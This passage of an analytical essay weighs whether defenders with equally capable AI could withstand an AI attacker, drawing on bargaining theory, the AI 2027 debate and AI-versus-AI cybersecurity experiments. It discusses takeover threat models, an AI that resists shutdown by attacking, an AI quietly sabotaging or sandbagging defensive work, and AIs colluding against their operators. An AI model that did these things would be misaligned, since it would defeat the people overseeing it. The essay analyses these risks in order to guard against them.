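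The models compare each side's total effort, so a side can have equally good AI and still fall behind because it runs fewer copies. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* similarly argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could still defeat people if they came to outnumber them and have more resources.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to make growth favour the attacker first and the defender later:

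- An attack on a fully protected point fails.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where it is much stronger than the defender.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one defensive missile at each incoming one and hits 80% of them. Two get through if ten come in, and 200 get through if 1,000 come in. The ship can't solve this by firing far more defensive missiles, because they would interfere with one another. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate their movements, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

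The models also cover only a single round of fighting, with no reinforcements or second waves. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, though they haven't studied this in depth. They leave attacks with diseases to future work.

### Why attackers may have the advantage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterrence by sabotage, that AI often favours the attacker. In biology, they say, developing a cure or another defence takes longer than creating and releasing a new threat. A disease also spreads while people work on a response, and many viruses still have no cure.

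Suppose infections double every five days, and a country needs 50 days to design a vaccine and another 50 to make and distribute it. By then infections could have doubled 20 times, which is a millionfold increase. If AI cuts the design work to a single day and changes nothing else, the vaccine arrives after about ten doublings, when infections have grown a little over a thousandfold. That is an enormous improvement, but the country could still be too late. (The numbers are invented, and a real epidemic would slow down as people changed their behaviour or became immune.)

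Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument about power grids and water systems. Their operators may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or even decades because the systems have to run without interruption, depend on old programs, or use software from a company that has closed. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders overlooked. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome web browser, is more resilient.

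*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attackers usually need less coordination and planning to exploit an existing weakness than defenders need to protect everything. For example, someone can make a fake video with widely available tools, but the response may require several platforms to work together and keep adapting.

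Corsi and colleagues classify the relevant factors but do not measure who wins. They also say that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly discuss terrorists who use AI against society's present defences. Their biological evidence comes from current medical practice, and AI might speed up some of the slow steps. Their other example is the failed American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles. That kind of defence may never provide full protection, so the example is weaker evidence about software, where a developer might eventually find nearly every flaw.

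### Would defences improve too?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons, then uses drones to find the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI 2027 scenario gives one side extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He points out that even in the scenario's pessimistic ending, people should have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

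He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings this to one or fewer, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes less than one new case on average. These factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap and are in place almost everywhere.

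A vaccine for a particular virus usually has to wait until someone has identified the virus. Filters and ultraviolet lamps work without anyone knowing which disease is coming, so defenders can install them years before an attack and avoid much of the delay that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

Buterin is also optimistic about software. He accepts that if only the attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker would find many flaws in the short term. But if developers had similar tools, he expects that they would eventually find all the important flaws before releasing a program, which is the point at which the defender wins in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. His evidence is fairly thin, since it includes a falling trend in bug rates that he took from an AI-generated survey. He also wants people to have AI advisers that help them resist persuasion, run on their own devices and are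 loyal to them. An adviser could be slightly less capable than the persuader and still help, and at first it might be enough for politicians, officials and key company staff to have one.

Buterin says all this depends on three conditions. Local authorities outside Consensus-1's control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not have so much influence over what people read and hear that nobody wants to build defences.

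He doesn't expect people to win a biological war cleanly, and says it would still be extremely dangerous. But he argues that an AI that already held a powerful position would have a strong reason not to attack if the attack were likely to fail even partially. Suppose the AI values its present position at 60, complete victory at 100 and defeat at zero. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%, so defences that lower the chance to 50% would deter it.

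Deterrence is much weaker against an AI that has little to lose. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that an AI that wants to survive and expects its operators to shut it down may prefer a small chance of a successful takeover to certain defeat. In the example above, an AI whose present position was worth nothing would attack at any chance of success above zero. Good defences could still defeat it, but the attack might do a lot of damage first.

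Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more confident that protective AI would win. Asked what would happen if someone programmed an AI to dominate others, he said it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AI systems would take down the badly behaved ones, as police and armies do (Perrigo, *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*).

LeCun's answer assumes that the defenders have "smarter" AI, so it isn't really about equal opponents. The comparison with the police also depends on an advantage. Police officers don't have to be cleverer than criminals because they usually have more people, better equipment and legal authority. They also catch many criminals only after a crime, which works because society can survive individual crimes. It would not work for an attack that killed most people.

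These disagreements affect who should have powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spread technologies that favour defenders and restrict those that could help attackers cause a catastrophe. Buterin worries more about one side getting far ahead, because he thinks defence is unrealistic in that case. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, although he also supports slowing the development of superintelligence. LeCun, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI a bigger danger than everything else. Wide access increases the number of people who could cause a disaster if AI favours attackers, but restricting access may leave most people without protection if AI favours defenders.

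### Who would build the defences?

The main reply to Buterin is that there may be no loyal AI to build the protective devices he describes. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo says that in the scenario's bad ending, nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company believes it has. That company's AI then uses its lead to prevent rivals from appearing, for example by arranging mergers or driving other companies out of business with better products. The only systems able to design Buterin's devices would be planning the attack, and they could sabotage the designs.

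Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence, working with a rival technology company, could prepare countermeasures quickly enough to defeat any particular method of attack. He also admits that real events would probably be messier than the quick victory in the scenario. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then, and he thinks making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

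The alignment researcher Abram Demski made a related objection in the comments. Buterin argues that biological weapons, hacking and persuasion might each fail, but Demski countered that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people can list. This is a reasonable warning against treating weaknesses in three attack scenarios as proof of safety. The objection applies less to general defences, such as spare food and isolated backup computers, which don't depend on predicting the exact attack. It is also less convincing if the defenders have an equally capable AI looking for unfamiliar methods.

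People might notice if their AI was secretly designing poor defences. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, the company would have some evidence that it was holding back, and could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle much, because the AI could run many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and the company's staff wouldn't agree on whether the omissions were suspicious. He accepted that things would be different if the whole company, including its leaders, distrusted the AI.

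Davidson's test also works only for ideas that people can think of and judge. If an AI is far better than the experts at research, its best ideas won't appear on their list. A second, independent AI would give a company a much better check, as long as the two systems weren't working together.

### Having a defence in time

Even loyal AI can produce a defence too late. Suppose the attacker reaches some level of AI first and needs *P* months from then to prepare its attack. The defender reaches the same level *L* months later and needs another *D* months to design and install its defences. The defender is ready in time only if

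*L* + *D* < *P*

If the attack takes 24 months to prepare and the defences take 15 months, a defender who is six months behind has three months to spare. If the attack takes only six months, the same defences will be nine months late even if the defender's AI was never behind. Equal capability makes *L* zero but doesn't change *D* or *P*.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about which of these cases is more realistic. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders, partly because the stronger AI might think of an attack they had missed or find a way to undermine their defences. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson answered that building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would both involve delays of several years, so being six months behind seemed fine.

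Davidson's answer works best against an AI that has to build factories and robots before it can do without people. It is less reassuring if the attack needs only a few computers or a small laboratory, while the defence has to reach millions of buildings. The leader could also use a long preparation period to slow its rivals down.

A defence can also be much weaker than designed if it is only partly installed. Suppose cleaner air cuts the spread of a disease fourfold, but only half of all indoor contact takes place in buildings that have it. Average transmission then falls to 62.5% of its old level, a 1.6-fold reduction. Even if Buterin's other two measures reach everyone, the total reduction is 7.2-fold instead of 18-fold. Each person with measles would still infect about 1.7 to 2.5 others, so the outbreak would keep growing.

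Defenders who follow the law also need other people's cooperation. A government may have to pass a budget before it can install filters in schools, and landlords may object to the cost. A security company that finds a flaw in a hospital's computers generally can't repair it without the hospital's permission. An attacker doesn't need any of these people to agree. Better AI could prepare the budget in minutes, but legislators would still have to vote for it.

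There is some reason to doubt that people would act early. Yudkowsky, commenting before he had read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by conversations with AI. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast, pre-emptive defences. Both examples concern dangers that people had already seen, and it is usually harder to get money for protection against one that hasn't happened yet. Still, two examples can't show that societies always wait too long, and much more advanced AI might make such work far cheaper.

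Buterin agrees that many of his measures would be unrealistic to install quickly in today's world. He says his argument gets stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that extra time would help. General defences benefit most from that time, because work on them can begin before either side has the AI that would make the attack possible. In the first example above, a 15-month programme that started a year before the attacker could begin preparing would have only three months left to run at that point. It would finish before even the six-month attack, whether or not the defender's AI had caught up.

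## What do results in cybersecurity show about defensive parity?

Cybersecurity offers the most direct evidence about equally capable attackers and defenders because researchers can set one AI to attack a computer network and another to defend it, then reset everything and try again, which nobody can do with an epidemic or a war. AI systems can also practise hacking against themselves. For these reasons, Lohn thinks cybersecurity may show some of AI's earliest and largest effects (*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, 2025).

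Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 further claims about how cyber conflict works, then asked how better AI would change each one. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design the network and can monitor it. He expects AI to strengthen some of these factors, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. He calls his assessments preliminary and doesn't try to say which side AI will favour overall.

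Whether AI favors attackers or defenders also depends on the measure used. Lohn mentions the likelihood of conflict, the money each side spends, the damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. If AI let a bank stop twice as many break-ins but made its security cost ten times as much, the bank would be safer, but the balance would have shifted toward attackers in terms of cost.

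Considering the factors separately is especially useful for the takeover question, because an unaligned AI would change some of them and not others. Lohn lists the risk of escalation as one defensive advantage. That risk may deter a government but may not deter an AI with no territory to lose. The AI would still have to get past every barrier between it and its target.

### AI agents on both sides

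In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which equally capable AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. Two teams were given identical computers with security flaws. On each team, one agent defended the team's computer while another attacked the opponent's, and all four agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full control of their computers, while the attackers knew only the target's network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the scoring system repeatedly checked whether each computer's services were still running.

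The 23 matches produced 46 attacks and 46 defences.

| Result | Number out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 | 28% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept services fully running | 11 | 24% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15% |

Defenders appear far more successful than attackers if success means repairing one flaw. If the two success rates were equal, a gap that large would appear about 2% of the time. But the defenders' lead disappears once they must also keep their services running, and neither of their success rates under stricter definitions differs significantly from the attackers' 28%.

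Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but 46 attempts are too few to establish that. On the table's third measure, the data fit anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The attack and defense rates also don't measure opposite outcomes. A defender can repair one flaw and still lose to an attacker who uses another, and a defender who repairs nothing counts as a failure even if nobody breaks in.

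A simpler count of the published match results, however, shows that defenders kept a computer safe and working more often than attackers broke into one. Of the 46 computers, 18 (39%) ran without interruption and kept the attacker out, 13 suffered a break-in, and the other 15 had no break-in but lost points because their services went down. The defenders' work doesn't explain all 18 successes, because in 11 of them the defender had repaired nothing and the attacker still failed.

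Fifteen computers went down without a break-in. Balassone and colleagues say that defending agents often interrupted services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw they were repairing. Capturing hidden data decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. The defenders' mistakes were therefore at least as large a problem as their opponents' skill.

The time limit probably helped the defenders, since a break-in is just the first stage of most attacks and only one attacker gained full control of a computer within 15 minutes. People also had to redirect some agents when they got stuck, so the matches weren't completely autonomous.

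### The same network with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested larger networks. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network with no defender, and again with another copy of Opus 4.6 defending it.

| Simulated network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | Captured 6 of 6 targets | Captured none |
| 30 computers | Captured 20 of 30 targets | Captured none |
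| Technology company | Took 11 of 13 computers in about 4 hours | Took 6 of 13 in about 12 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | Took 16 computers in about 48 hours | Took none in about 7 hours |

In the first two rows, the defending agents covered every computer. When a single agent protected one computer, the attacker went around it and captured four of six targets on the small network and between 18 and 21 of 30 on the larger one. This is the same problem as in the example of the hundred power stations, with AI of equal quality on both sides.

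The table makes defenders look more successful than they were, because in the 30-computer network the defending agents kept the attacker out by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A company that did this would have shut itself down, and its defense would have failed under the stricter rules of the Balassone competition.

The last row overstates the defender's contribution. The undefended attack ran for five sessions, and in the first, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took only three computers. That session is a fairer comparison with the defended attack, in which the attacker took none in seven hours, than the full total of 16 computers in 48 hours. The network was also fairly secure to begin with, and strong passwords and other existing precautions provided most of the protection. The attacker also failed when a weaker model called alias2-mini was defending,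 even though that model put its protective rules on its own machine instead of on the network it was supposed to protect.

The technology company had fewer such precautions, so the defender's ability mattered more. Opus 4.6 made the attack take three times as long, but it eventually lost because it overlooked a monitoring system that had recorded the new main passwords it set. With the weaker alias2-mini defending, the attacker took over 11 computers in under five hours, much as it had with no defender. alias2-mini had noticed the attacker sooner than Opus 4.6 did, but it made poor use of the warning and later locked itself out of its own machine.

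All the defenders of the technology company and of the health and government network had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and every administrator password. That is partly realistic, because an organisation should know its own network better than an intruder does. But an attacker who had secretly been inside for months would be at much less of a disadvantage. Each defended test on these two networks ran only once per defending model, and both papers come largely from Alias Robotics, a security company whose software ran the agents. The papers provide the best available evidence on matched opponents, but other groups should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

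Future tests could also measure the harm defenders do to their own side. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that combines how far the attacker gets, how badly the attack affects essential systems and how much disruption the defence causes. Its design uses fixed rules for familiar threats and a language model to investigate the rest, because a busy network produces records faster than current models can read them. A defender with equally good AI may therefore still be at a disadvantage if it has to read everything and the attacker doesn't.

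### Attacks on networks that nobody is defending

The most widely reported results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, and measure how well a model attacks when no opponent is defending. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

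A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Neither network had an active defender or the usual defensive software, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The designers had planted the flaws for an attacker to find. These tests are more like unopposed tasks than contests. Like Claude's work on speeding up code, they show how quickly an ability is growing. According to AISI, the length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and both newer models then beat that trend. But a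 defender using the same models might have improved just as fast.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network had no deliberately planted route to a takeover. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

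A change from failing every time to succeeding every time resembles a high value of *r* in Tullock's formula, where a moderate improvement turns near-certain defeat into near-certain victory. If attacks on real networks are this sensitive to improvements in AI, a defence that is good enough against one generation may be useless against the next. But Zero Energy didn't adapt to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network's computers ran automatic protection, but no person or AI responded. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error let them start further inside the network than intended.

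GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took about 15 hours, which is plenty of time for a security team to cut off an intruder if the team notices. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

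Many organisations may not notice AI agents looking for weaknesses in their systems. When AISI had agents do this in a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial detection system didn't flag any of their activity as a security event.

### Using the same models for repair

Defenders can also use these models to find and repair flaws in their own software before an attacker finds them. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, showed that AI systems could make such repairs automatically. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, saying it was too powerful, and announced it alongside a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

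According to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*, Palo Alto Networks reported that AI-assisted testing had uncovered 75 security issues across more than 130 products. The issues corresponded to 26 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Finding these flaws makes users safer only after someone writes fixes and the users install them.

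Defenders may not need the best model to scan their code. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of using AI in its own cyber defence, reports that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well if people organise the task properly. The government teams did best when they gave models narrow jobs within a fixed process and had a human expert check anything important. Similarly, every model AISI tried on its own systems found flaws worth fixing.

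If so, finding flaws resembles a contest with a low *r*, in which neither a defender who is slightly behind nor an attacker with a slightly older model loses much. Who benefits then depends on who searches first and who can act on the results. The owner of the software has the source code and can start searching before release, but has to repair a flaw without breaking anything else, whereas an attacker can use it immediately.

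Keeping services running while repairing a flaw seems to be the hard part of defense. In the Balassone matches, defending agents detected a flaw on 28 of the 46 computers and repaired one on 25, but they kept all services running on only 11 of those. A company would test a repair before installing it on a hospital's computers. Better AI can shorten the tests, but it can't always remove the need to schedule an interruption.

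### Is a few months long enough?

Developers who release a powerful model to defenders first are trying to give them time. How much time they get depends partly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once such a model is public, its developer can't monitor its users or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February. On simulated networks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so defenders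 seem to have less time than before until open models catch up.

Suppose a developer uses a new closed model to find a flaw and has a repair ready on the day of the model's release. If half of the remaining users install the repair each month, about 6% are still exposed after four months and fewer than 1% after seven. If it takes six months for half of them to install it, 63% are exposed after four months and 45% after seven. (The rates are invented.)

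A few months could therefore be enough for a web browser that updates itself, but not for the power grids and water systems described earlier, where repairs can take years. Even the 6% is a problem if it includes a hospital, because attackers can search for users who haven't updated, and may learn what to look for from the published repair. Haigh advises organisations to install repairs within hours, and to take systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them. Larger projects are much slower. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is building a national AI-powered defence system that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

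The lag could be longer for the newest capabilities. AISI warned that its July comparison couldn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. Haigh nevertheless expected open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Attackers could gain such capabilities sooner by stealing a closed model or getting around its safeguards.

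All this concerns criminals and governments that have to wait for someone to release a model. An unaligned AI might itself be the most advanced model. Defenders with only open models would then start four to seven months behind. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the AI could carry out tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the defenders' models could. The tests with alias2-mini suggest that a weaker defender can protect a network that is already secure but may be little help on one that isn't.

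Open models' one compensating advantage is price. At the prices AISI used, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, but so could an attacker. Extra computing during play made up for a weaker model in the board game Hex. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro stalled early on the simulated networks, and repeating an attempt 70 times may not get a model past a step it can't do.

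### Which findings apply outside software?

Repair is the part of cybersecurity that carries over least to defence against disease. A software company can write a fix once and send it to a billion devices at almost no extra cost, but every building needs its own air filters and every person needs their own vaccine dose. Evidence that AI speeds up software repair is therefore weak evidence about defence against disease.

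Attacks on computers are also easier to recover from. Lohn notes that many researchers consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, though he adds that this view may understate the value of stolen information. An organisation with good backups can lose every server and still restore most of its work. Defensive parity includes surviving an attack, so backups help defenders reach it, but they have no equivalent when an attack kills people.

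A defence against biological weapons or drones, like a defence against hackers, should probably be judged by whether ordinary life can continue while it works. A government could stop an epidemic by confining everyone to their homes, but if nobody delivered food, it would be making the same mistake as the agents that cut off all 30 computers.

Preparation should also help defenders outside cybersecurity. The simulated health and government network held out even with a poor defender because people had secured it in advance, and that advantage didn't depend on having AI as good as the attacker's. Physical defences such as stored food and isolated power supplies could help in the same way, although they cost far more than setting a strong password.

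Software and the physical world are not completely separate, however. Lohn points out that cyberattacks can in principle cause disasters in almost every other field, and an AI that breaks into a data centre gains computing power it can use for other work. It could also skip a well-defended network and look for an easier one. In the experiments with active defenders, the attacker had to attack a particular network, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker that can choose among thousands.

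## Would equally capable AIs oppose one another?

In the cybersecurity experiments, the defending AI always worked for the defender. People who rely on AI to protect them from another AI also need it to stay on their side, and equal capability doesn't guarantee that it will. Two equally capable systems might fight, but they might also agree to divide what people own. Such collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against the interests of the people who deployed them, would make the defenders' AI an ally of the attacker.

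### Ten AIs with a 10% chance each

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future with one dominant AI to a future with many. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity, then an AI that defeats all the others has a 10% chance of being aligned, while if a large number of AIs survive, about 10% of them will be. They think a future with many AIs is probably safer, because the aligned ones could act as humanity's advocates and people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

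If each of ten surviving AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But if all ten come from the same training method and share any flaw it produces, they are either all aligned or all unaligned, and the chance stays at 10%.

One aligned AI may not be enough, either. Suppose exactly one of the ten is aligned and all ten are equally strong. If the other nine fight separately, Tullock's formula gives the aligned AI a 10% chance of winning, whatever the value of *r*. If the nine join forces, its chance is still 10% at *r* = 1 but falls to 1.2% at *r* = 2. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs are aligned. The size of that critical mass depends partly on whether the other AIs cooperate. The chance that at least half of the ten are aligned is about one in 600.

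If the AIs do oppose one another, a long, inconclusive war might make humanity a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a future with many AIs, but they accept that gambling on a single AI could be safer if such wars were likely enough.

The thought experiment also assumes that several AIs survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first power-seeking AI to attack potential rivals as soon as it can. Whether a rival survives depends on how far behind it is and how long attack and defence take. In one of their examples, the second AI is months behind while attacks and defences take only days, which gives at least a 92% chance that a single AI ends up in control.

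### Making collusion difficult

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can get reliable help from AI systems they don't trust by organising the systems so that they can't easily collude. He would divide a large project among many systems. Some would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry out its parts, and separate systems would monitor the work.

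Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Effect of a refusal | The plot can succeed without everyone | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposing goals |
| Communication | Any two AIs can exchange messages | Information flows through limited channels |
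| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | One-off, and hard to observe |
| Knowledge | All the AIs know about these conditions | They lack this shared knowledge |

He says developers already have practical reasons to choose the conditions in the last column. A varied group of systems tends to produce better proposals and catch more mistakes. A fixed model that keeps no memory of earlier problems also gives more stable results.

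The effect of a refusal depends on how people use the critics' answers. Suppose ten AI critics review a deceptive plan, and each has an independent 80% chance of going along with it. If people reject the plan whenever any critic objects, it gets through 11% of the time. If they accept it whenever a majority goes along, it gets through 97% of the time. Ten copies that always answer alike would let it through 80% of the time under either rule. But the strict rule also produces more false alarms for people to investigate. If each critic independently objects to 5% of good plans, at least one will object to about 40% of them.

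A larger plot also leaves less for each member. If a group of AIs has a 30% chance of seizing all the world's resources and would share them equally, each member expects 15% of the total in a group of two, but only 3% in a group of ten. People could break up the larger plot by offering the first informer a reward worth more than 3% of the total. This would work only if the informer trusted the offer and people believed the informer.

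Identical AI systems can work against each other. In the cybersecurity experiments, copies of the same Claude model attacked and defended against one another because researchers gave them opposing tasks. But the copies had no obvious reason to collude, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what they would do if they could gain from colluding.

Drexler argues against the claim that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude, so he only needs to show that some workable designs prevent it. Developers might still choose other designs. A company that wants an AI to run a project for a month will probably give it memory, internet access and a way to contact other agents, all of which make collusion easier. His approach also needs someone with authority over all the AI systems involved, and nobody has that authority over systems that belong to rival companies or countries.

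### Why AIs might cooperate anyway

The main argument against relying on such designs is that AIs much more intelligent than their designers would notice that they could all gain by cooperating, even if their goals differ. Suppose two AIs have unrelated goals and expect people to switch them both off. If they overpower people together and then toss a coin for control of the world, each raises its chance of achieving its goal from zero to 50%.

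The AIs would gain nothing from this deal if their goals were exact opposites, so that each thought the other's victory was as bad as its own would be good. Giving AIs opposing tasks might create some of that hostility. However, an AI can want to find errors in another's plans without wanting the opposite of everything the other wants.

By the same reasoning, an AI could side with people against another AI. AIs are more likely to ally with each other than with people only if they can offer each other more than people can, or trust each other more than they trust people. They might build that trust by inspecting each other's code. They could also create a joint successor whose goals combined theirs. If one wanted factories and the other wanted telescopes, the successor could build both in agreed proportions.

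*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses this kind of merger but notes that an AI might lie about what code it is running and what data it is using. The essay also doubts that AIs of roughly human ability would cooperate so closely. Evolution strongly favoured people who could understand other people, whereas developers will probably emphasise that skill less in AI. Mergers might therefore take some time to arrive, and people might be able to negotiate to include some of their own values in the combined goals. The essay describes this as possible but hard to analyse, and expresses nervousness about it.

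AIs would find it easier to trust one another if most of them were nearly identical, and there are economic reasons to expect that they will be. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will find it cheaper to use a copy of an existing model than to train their own. Those that do train one may imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers also use existing models to help build new ones, which could pass on the same flaws.

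If similar training produces similar goals, nearly all the AIs will be aligned or nearly all will be unaligned. In the earlier example, the chance of having at least one aligned AI falls from 65% toward 10%. Unaligned copies could also wait until they were strong enough to act together, so people might never get a warning from one that tried too early and failed.

But similar training may not produce similar goals. Developers adapt the same basic model to different jobs, and the extra training could change its goals. People are built much alike, and they still go to war. Even perfect copies can compete if each pursues its own interests. If two companies each tell a copy of the same AI to make its owner as rich as possible, the copies will compete for the same customers. Their similarity would help them predict each other, but it would not remove the conflict.

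### When would rivals make a deal?

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses the bargaining model of war, a standard theory in political science, to examine whether opponents would fight. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a way to divide it that both would prefer to war. If side A wins with probability *p*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, then war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If the sides are equally strong and war destroys 20% of the resources, war is worth 40% of the original total to each. Both do better under any deal that gives A between 40% and 60% and B the rest.

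Goldstein analyses a conflict between AI and humanity, but the same calculation applies to two AIs, which might make a deal at people's expense. Suppose each AI controls 40% of the world's resources and people hold the other 20%, which they can't defend. If the AIs are equally strong, fight for everything, and destroy a fifth of it in the war, each can expect 40% on average, which is no more than it already has. They therefore have a reason to divide the people's share instead, which gives each of them 50%.

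Such deals can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If war would destroy 20% of the resources and each AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of the original total by fighting, and no division can give both of them that much. With that loss, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

Goldstein thinks AI and people are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. An AI's test scores don't translate into its chances of victory, and there have been no wars between AI and people to learn from. Either side might also bluff. Some people may be so sure AI will always obey that they see no need to bargain with it.

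A deal can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but B will have an 80% chance of winning a war next year, and a war at either time would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. If A attacks today, it can expect to get 40% (half of the 80% that survives). If A waits, B will demand at least 64% (80% of the 80% that survives), which leaves A with no more than 36%. If the side that wins today keeps its gains, and next year's division is what matters, A does better to attack now, even though both sides agree about the odds. Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful.

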